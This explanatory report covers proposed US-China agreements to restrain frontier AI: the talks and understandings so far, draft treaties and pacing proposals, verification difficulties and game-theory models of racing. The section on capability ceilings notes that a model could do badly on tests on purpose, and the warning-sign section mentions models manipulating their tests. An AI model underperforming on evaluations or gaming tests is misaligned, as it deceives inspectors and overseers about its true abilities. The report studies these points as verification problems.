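# US-China agreements to restrain advanced AI: verification, incentives to cheat and durability

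## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

Under a US-China restraint agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), each government would limit the development of frontier AI on condition that the other does too. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. No such agreement exists. As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, a planned channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and an understanding about human control of military AI. The US Treasury secretary described the understanding on television, but neither government has published it.

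Calls for stronger measures come largely from people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a system. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A country that paused alone would let its rival pull ahead, which is why a conditional pause, in which each country stops if the other does, is appealing. The Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" in an American official text of 2026 means any AI incident, including one that involves only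 today's models.

### How frontier models are built, and who builds them

Developers build frontier models in data centres, which house many thousands of specialised chips along with the power and cooling to run them. Training produces the model, which starts as billions of more or less arbitrary numbers. The chips pass text and other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the model for solving tasks. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or work through a long job for someone. The same chips can do both. "Compute" means the chips and running time that either one uses.

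Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. A hundred thousand of them running for 90 days at 40% of that rate would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Analysts also convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents". Both units measure computing resources and are a rough guide at best to what the resulting model can do, since a better method can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

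In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the major American companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The term has no agreed definition but usually means a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. China's best-known developer is DeepSeek. The newspaper reported that Chinese companies follow a state-sanctioned strategy of fitting AI into manufacturing, robotics and other industries, and that they have far less money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese companies that had gone public. Many Americans doubt that China is indifferent to AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the paper that China's lag is not a strategic choice.

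Officials mostly assert the size of that lag rather than measure it. President Trump claimed in September that the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Remler said that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained for months of too little compute, and that some thought they might never catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But his estimate is about hardware, and models can spread faster than chip factories. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.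 It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the United States as ahead and China as close enough to believe it can catch up. His description is less precise but may be more useful to a negotiator.

Both governments have a motive to make the gap sound wide, which is another reason to treat "a year" with caution. An American president likes to announce a lead, and Chinese negotiators, the Los Angeles Times observed, have a history of winning concessions by pleading that their country is behind.

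### The talks under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed that their governments would hold formal talks but did not say what the talks should produce. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. That staffing is consistent with the view in Geopolitechs' *China Announces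 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, that the Chinese government treated the dialogue chiefly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans came to discuss managing risk.

Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. The only participant the newspaper names, Remler, was on the American side, so this account may be one-sided. The agenda is also unclear, since Brookings describes a meeting about military applications. The talks produced no concrete understanding. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls their outcomes "modest".

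The one substantive result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), a US national-security outlet. This statement covers only the decision to fire, though people often summarise it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It is consistent with using AI to interpret early-warning radar or to rank options for a president in a crisis, and either use could push a human towards the wrong decision.

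The Geneva dialogue then lapsed when the US administration changed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it but found little interest.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Anthropic revived the subject in spring 2026 when it unveiled Mythos, a model that officials and people in the industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm about it in both capitals. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, with its form "yet to be determined". At the summit the two presidents agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Chinese government announced the dialogue after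 the visit, but the Asia Society later still counted the Lima sentence as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Bessent, who took charge of the American side, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. At the meeting, US officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related security incidents. The summit produced two written versions of that proposal.

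According to a White House fact sheet, the United States and China established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". EdexLive's *US President Donald Trump and China President Xi Jinping* (2026) reproduces the fact sheet's AI passages. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items and the same month.

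The American and Chinese accounts differ. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and Chinese official texts have continued to use "artificial intelligence". The Chinese readout also includes two points missing from the American AI passages: that the countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun added a few days later that China wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. The American text doesn't include that position either.

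Trump's remarks suggest that he does not favor restraint. Before the summit he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, speaking at the White House, described a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. It is hard to derive a common policy on limits from these two statements.

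The incident channel is the most practical item on the list, but much of it remains to be designed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would trigger a call or what a notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Something similar happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

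### Shenzhen, and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Officials' written and spoken accounts differed more for this meeting than for any other.

According to the Chinese written account of the meeting, a Xinhua report carried by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account contains nothing about military AI. About a day after the meeting, the White House had not released a readout, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and no published American text has been found since.

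More has been said aloud than put in writing. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone picking out a truck, while the second covers only major operations. Bessent fell back on the second a little later in the interview. He did not explain what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a commander need only approve the operation as a whole or must confirm each strike. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks.

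Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit in Shenzhen he had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements can be consistent, since a deal between two presidents is hardly global regulation, but the remark about guardrails is too vague to be strong evidence of an agreement.

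If Bessent's account is fully accurate, Shenzhen would extend the idea behind Lima from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. But it would still cover only the use of AI. Either country could train as powerful a model as it liked and give it to its armed forces without breaking the promise, provided that a person gave the order.

There is little public record of the dialogue. The September texts set its next exchange for November, and observers expected it around the Shenzhen summit, but neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting, carried by Global Times, nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they are expected to meet one-on-one, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. Reuters identified tariffs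 as the unfinished business for that meeting.

### Dialogue, confidence-building and arms control

Three terms help distinguish what the two governments have done from what a restraint agreement would require. In a dialogue, officials exchange views without taking on new obligations. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Arms control limits capabilities or conduct and usually comes with verification, which means collecting and judging evidence that a party is keeping its commitments. A restraint agreement would be a form of arms control.

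Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks that the September 2026 dialogue and channel would not restrain AI innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them, and that they come with no means of verification or enforcement. She recommends judging them as confidence-building measures. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings fit that description less well, because each describes something a government should refrain from doing, but neither gives the other side a way to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. The same difficulty applies to Lima, because an outsider who watches a missile launch cannot see whether a human or a machine chose it.

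Confidence-building measures nonetheless have a respectable history. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea between their navies. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A hotline delivers such a warning quickly and from the right person, but the recipient can ignore it. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces as it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

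Experts disagree about whether the present steps could grow into limits. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The history of the hotline supports her view to some extent, since it eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. But that took 24 years, and the centers improved communication rather than limiting weapons.

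## What would an agreement to restrain AI development limit?

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings concern what armed forces do with AI once they have it. A restraint agreement would also have to cover how models are built. Governments could ban certain uses, control the release of dangerous models, agree on warning signs that trigger a pause, or limit the size of training runs, the number of chips or the research itself. These options run roughly from weakest to strongest, but the stronger ones are not always harder to check. A limit on chips is easier to check than a ban on certain uses, because inspectors can count chips, while a banned use leaves very little for an outsider to see.

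### What an inspector would have to see

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. To check such a ban, an inspector would have to read the logs of what people at a company, or in an army, asked a model to do. No army is likely to allow that. The ban might survive anyway, since neither government gains much when a stranger gets help with a pathogen, but it would then depend on that shared interest much more than on inspection.

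Tests before release come next in Amodei's ranking, perhaps run through a global standards body. The inspector needs the finished model, time to test it, and some assurance that the company then releases the same one. But a company can do a lot with a model it never releases. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary on a partisan website. When Anthropic slowed down in November, a treaty about release would have covered its pause on the general release of new frontier models, but not its separate decision to delay the start of training for its next one by at least six weeks.

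An agreement based on warning signs needs inspectors inside the laboratories more or less permanently. They might monitor how much of the research AI does by itself, or whether models have begun to manipulate their own tests, neither of which is visible in satellite images.

Inspectors would check a cap on training runs partly by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the hours they spent training. The hours are hard to verify because a data centre that is training a model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. A cap on the chips themselves partly avoids this problem, because what the chips are doing matters less if a country has too few to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would follow chips from the few factories that make them to the data centres that house them, and look for undeclared stocks. But this cap would also restrict ordinary business,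 since companies use the same chips to run finished models.

Research leaves less evidence than anything else an agreement might limit, because an idea for a better training method can fit in an email. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, or read training code to look for unfamiliar methods.

### A ban above a fixed size: the MIRI draft

The strictest of the detailed proposals limits training, chips and research. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published it as a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring,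 and smaller runs would need neither.

The treaty separately bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that already exist when it takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had openly released many of them. Governments can't stop people from running the released models, but they could stop anyone from changing them much.

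The main MIRI limit, about 10^24 FLOP for a training run, is low. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a Geneva security-policy centre, puts the threshold for advanced systems in South Korean and Chinese frameworks near 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its rated speed would pass the MIRI limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and that better methods will get more from a run of any given size. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

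A cap on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so one small hidden cluster would be of little use for an illegal training run. Secretly linking many of them would work better, so the draft forbids that too.

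Governments would have 120 days to find the clusters and bring them into declared facilities. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

A developer planning a training run in the monitored band would hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and they could request copies of the model during training. Each government could therefore block the other's medium-sized projects. This veto would reassure a government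 that fears cheating, but it could also cause constant quarrels even if both governments were obeying the rules.

The research ban covers work that advances frontier AI and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on computing alone would become less effective over time, since the FLOP needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. They would exempt safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars. They also think the ban is more enforceable than it sounds, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. But that is still a lot of people to monitor. Inspectors would have to establish what each of them was working on, and a government that wanted to cheat would choose researchers who were unlikely to reveal it.

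Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general on a four-year term, would do the daily work and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so either government could undo a tighter limit by withholding consent. As AI methods improve, an unchanged limit gets looser every year, so the veto favours whichever government wants to develop AI faster.

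Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They don't think the United States and China could manage it alone, because other developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would have to bring everyone else into the agreement or hold them back. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and they propose getting there in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. The incident channel planned in September 2026 would fit that early stage, though the two governments' statements don't commit them to the later ones.

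### A ceiling that rises: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants the two governments to control chips, but would let them keep training stronger models for a while. The group recommends, rather than predicts, the scenario in its July 2026 *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the announcement, the group put the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 without decisive action by the two governments, and at 2040 with it.

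Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, sets out the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments make their deal in the late 2020s. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train stronger models in those data centres under a ceiling on the models' abilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and anyone in the world can use the resulting models.

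In the mid-2030s they stop development at about the level of the best human experts. For the rest of the decade they use large numbers of these models, confined to data centres, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, if everyone is satisfied with the result, development resumes and continues to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten also describes the pause as lasting about ten years, but those dates put it closer to five.

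Inspectors can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but they can only test a model's abilities once there is a model to test. A run could therefore exceed a ceiling on abilities before anyone knew. A model could also do badly on the tests on purpose, and inspectors would then approve something stronger than they thought. But unlike a limit in FLOP, a ceiling on abilities does not go out of date when methods improve, provided that the tests are good.

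Plan A also limits what the countries do with their models. Alexander imagines AI-driven growth of 150% a year in the United States and 100% in China. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. An agreement that kept the two countries' models equal could still let one country become overwhelmingly strong. To prevent this, the scenario confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This goes far beyond counting chips, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting it.

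The planners chose this pace partly because they expect the deal to collapse eventually, so they want to have made good use of the time within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues plan for a longer halt and therefore need an agreement that lasts longer.

The two plans differ most over research. Plan A would make AI research public instead of banning it. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research will probably produce a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, after which controlling large data centres would no longer help. He wanted research confined to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could run it in secret.

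One of the scenario's authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Plan A does include efforts to slow the improvement of methods, and the same author conceded that Plan S, a stricter option in the document, might be better. Another variant, "Plan A*", would leave methods unrestricted and limit the supply of chips much more heavily. Its advantage is that inspectors can count chips. The variant's proponent guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

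### Slowing down without stopping: Amodei and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Proposals from inside the industry would limit less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for model capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He specified that this did not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

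The two hardest measures in Amodei's ranking are the ones relevant to a US-China agreement. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. The other is "full pacing" or even a pause, with governments substantially limiting the overall rate of development. According to The Times of Israel, Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with its deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategically and could make development much safer.

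*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that outsiders cannot measure an AI's rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. The column notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The objection is strong against a speed limit that works like a missile cap, but weaker against the version Amodei has since proposed for American law.

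In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei listed speed limits among five principles for legislation. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A rate of development can't be measured, but evaluators inside a company could check a waiting period using a date and a record of what the model did afterwards. The Chinese and American governments would still have to let such evaluators in, and somebody would have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

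A 90-day delay would matter to an American company acting alone. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so 90 days is between a quarter and a half of that lead. The company would actually lose less of its lead than this, because people could continue the research and use older models to help them. The loss still explains why he wants China to slow down too.

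It is less clear what Amodei would offer China in return. Any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the September essay, he also asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which suggests that he included the top option in his ranking mostly for completeness.

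More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from 2026. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments could then choose whether to use those tools. The letter does not specify a quantity to limit or a level at which to stop. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, ask what "pacing" means. They favour preparing now for a possible slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. People agree much more easily on proposals this general, so the signatures on the letter are poor evidence that the signatories would all support any particular limit.

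### Agreed brakes and response levels

A government that is reluctant to slow down today might still promise to slow down under specified conditions. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes such a pact. Wagman is a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who previously led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She argues that the two governments need to agree beforehand on warning signs that a dangerous ability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, even if they disagree on how fast AI should advance. They also need to agree on which steps in development will slow or stop when those signs appear.

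Wagman's proposed warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. She also lists unusual jumps in the use of computing power, and development practices that make it harder for humans to see what the models are doing. Computing power is the only one of these that outsiders have much hope of measuring. For the others, each government would depend on evidence from inside the other country's companies. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and ensure that a country would lose more than it gained by it.

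Her pact is attractive because it would require little of either country when they sign it. But the two governments would still have to agree on numbers, such as how much growth is "rapid", and on who decides that a sign has appeared. The country that was ahead at that moment would have the most to lose from agreeing that it had. If the sign were the share of code that AI writes, Anthropic's figure of more than 80% might mean that the two countries should already be slowing down.

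Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-affiliated research institute in Beijing, argues that no single threshold can stay valid and proposes response levels instead. The MIRI draft illustrates his concern, since its limits need regular tightening to keep the same effect. With response levels, negotiators would not have to pick one permanent number, but both governments would still have to agree on which level they had reached.

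The table compares the proposals that specify, or at least point towards, something to limit.

| Proposal | Quantity limited | Evidence required | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of existing models above 10^23; undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; frontier research | Chip registers, inspectors on site, training code and data, interviews with researchers | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially decades |
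| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Models' abilities, under a shared rising ceiling; chips outside audited data centres | Chip production and sales records, audits of data centres, tests of models | Late 2020s to about 2040, with a pause from the mid-2030s |
| Speed limit (Amodei) | Use of a new frontier model to build its successors | Date on which training ended; records of the model's later work | 60 to 90 days for each model, extendable |
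| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No quantity named; asks for tools to pace automated AI development | Depends on the tools | None named |
| Warning-sign pact (Wagman) | Specified development steps, once agreed signs appear | Continuing evidence from inside laboratories; computing use | Starts when the signs appear |

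## Why would either government refuse to sign, or cheat after signing?

Under a limit on frontier AI, the United States and China would give up models that they could otherwise build. Before signing, and at any time afterwards, each government would compare keeping to the limit with racing, meaning developing frontier AI as fast as it can, openly or in secret. Its best choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two well-known games that could describe the situation, and an agreement looks much more likely to last in one than in the other.

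### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with invented payoffs. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back; if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Signing an agreement does not change these payoffs, so a government in this position would sign and then cheat unless it feared discovery.

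Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has the structure of a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. In the paper's example, a government that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 10) than by racing (2). If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing course alone.

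The games differ on whether a government that races while the other holds back does better or worse than it would if both held back. That depends largely on how dangerous the government thinks racing is.

### How dangerous would racing have to look?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values winning the race at 1, surviving behind its rival at 0, shared restraint at 1/2, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries at minus K. If K is 1, the drop from falling behind to catastrophe is as large as the drop from winning to falling behind.

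Now suppose that one government races secretly while the other keeps its promise. With probability r it causes a catastrophe. If it avoids one, it wins with probability q, and otherwise the other country notices in time and wins instead. The cheat can expect (1 − r)q − rK. Cheating is no better than restraint when this is at most 1/2, which rearranges to:

r ≥ (q − 1/2) / (q + K)

Suppose cheating had a 90% chance of winning a secret lead (q = 0.9). Even with no risk of detection, a government would keep its promise if it put the chance that cheating would lead to catastrophe at 21% or more for K = 1, where K measures how bad the catastrophe would be. For K = 5, the threshold would be 7%. Inspections could lower these thresholds by making a secret lead harder to win. If they cut q to 0.6, the threshold for K = 1 would fall to about 6%.

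The table gives one government's payoffs for q = 0.9 and K = 1, assuming that two racers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one and that each would have an even chance of winning.

| This government | Its rival | Payoff if r = 5% | Payoff if r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.805 | 0.425 |
| Races | Races | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.045 | −0.175 |

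If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. At 25%, they face a stag hunt, in which each does better by showing restraint if the other does too, but by racing if the other races. A government would then need to be at least 80% sure that its rival was keeping the agreement before restraint became the better choice. At a 50% risk, 27% confidence would be enough. Fear of AI can therefore partly replace trust between the governments, but only if both of them feel it.

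Some theorists doubt that even extreme danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The illustration can produce the same result if the rival is racing anyway and a second racer adds no danger. A government then faces the same chance of catastrophe whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe (K) doesn't affect its decision. But if the risk is 25% with only the rival racing, holding back becomes the better choice once a second racer would raise the risk above 45% for K = 1, or about 30% for K = 5.

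*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) also allows for catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Its model can produce a race, a stag hunt, or a world in which both countries pause out of self-interest. It can also produce a fourth outcome, which the symmetrical illustration leaves out: the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more reassuring about the country behind. In its model, that country uses a risky technology before catching up only if the two are highly adversarial and it is quite capable.

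The results of all these models depend on how much danger governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and argue that public and expert concern is rising. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That polling is useful evidence about American voters, but weak evidence about officials in either capital. A government that put r at 2% would keep its promise without detection only if K were about 19.

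### What the racing models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that has already begun. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

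In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how cautious it can be and still win. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so at maximum enmity a lead of 0.3 goes with a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the overall risk when capabilities are public from 42% to 23%.

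But the model gives teams no option to stop, and at maximum enmity a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The model helps explain why racing teams cut corners, but it is much less useful for judging whether they would start racing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by being slightly less cautious.

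Two states compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but they cut corners drastically if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. They use the race for the atomic bomb to show that uncertainty can also be dangerous. Not knowing how far Germany had got helped push the Americans to put speed ahead of safety, and Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

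The worrying case for the United States and China is a narrow gap between them combined with AI that rapidly improves its own successors, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive. Inspections could help the two countries trust each other while an agreement lasted. But if it collapsed, they could race more recklessly because inspections had shown them how close they were.

### The advantage of cheating first

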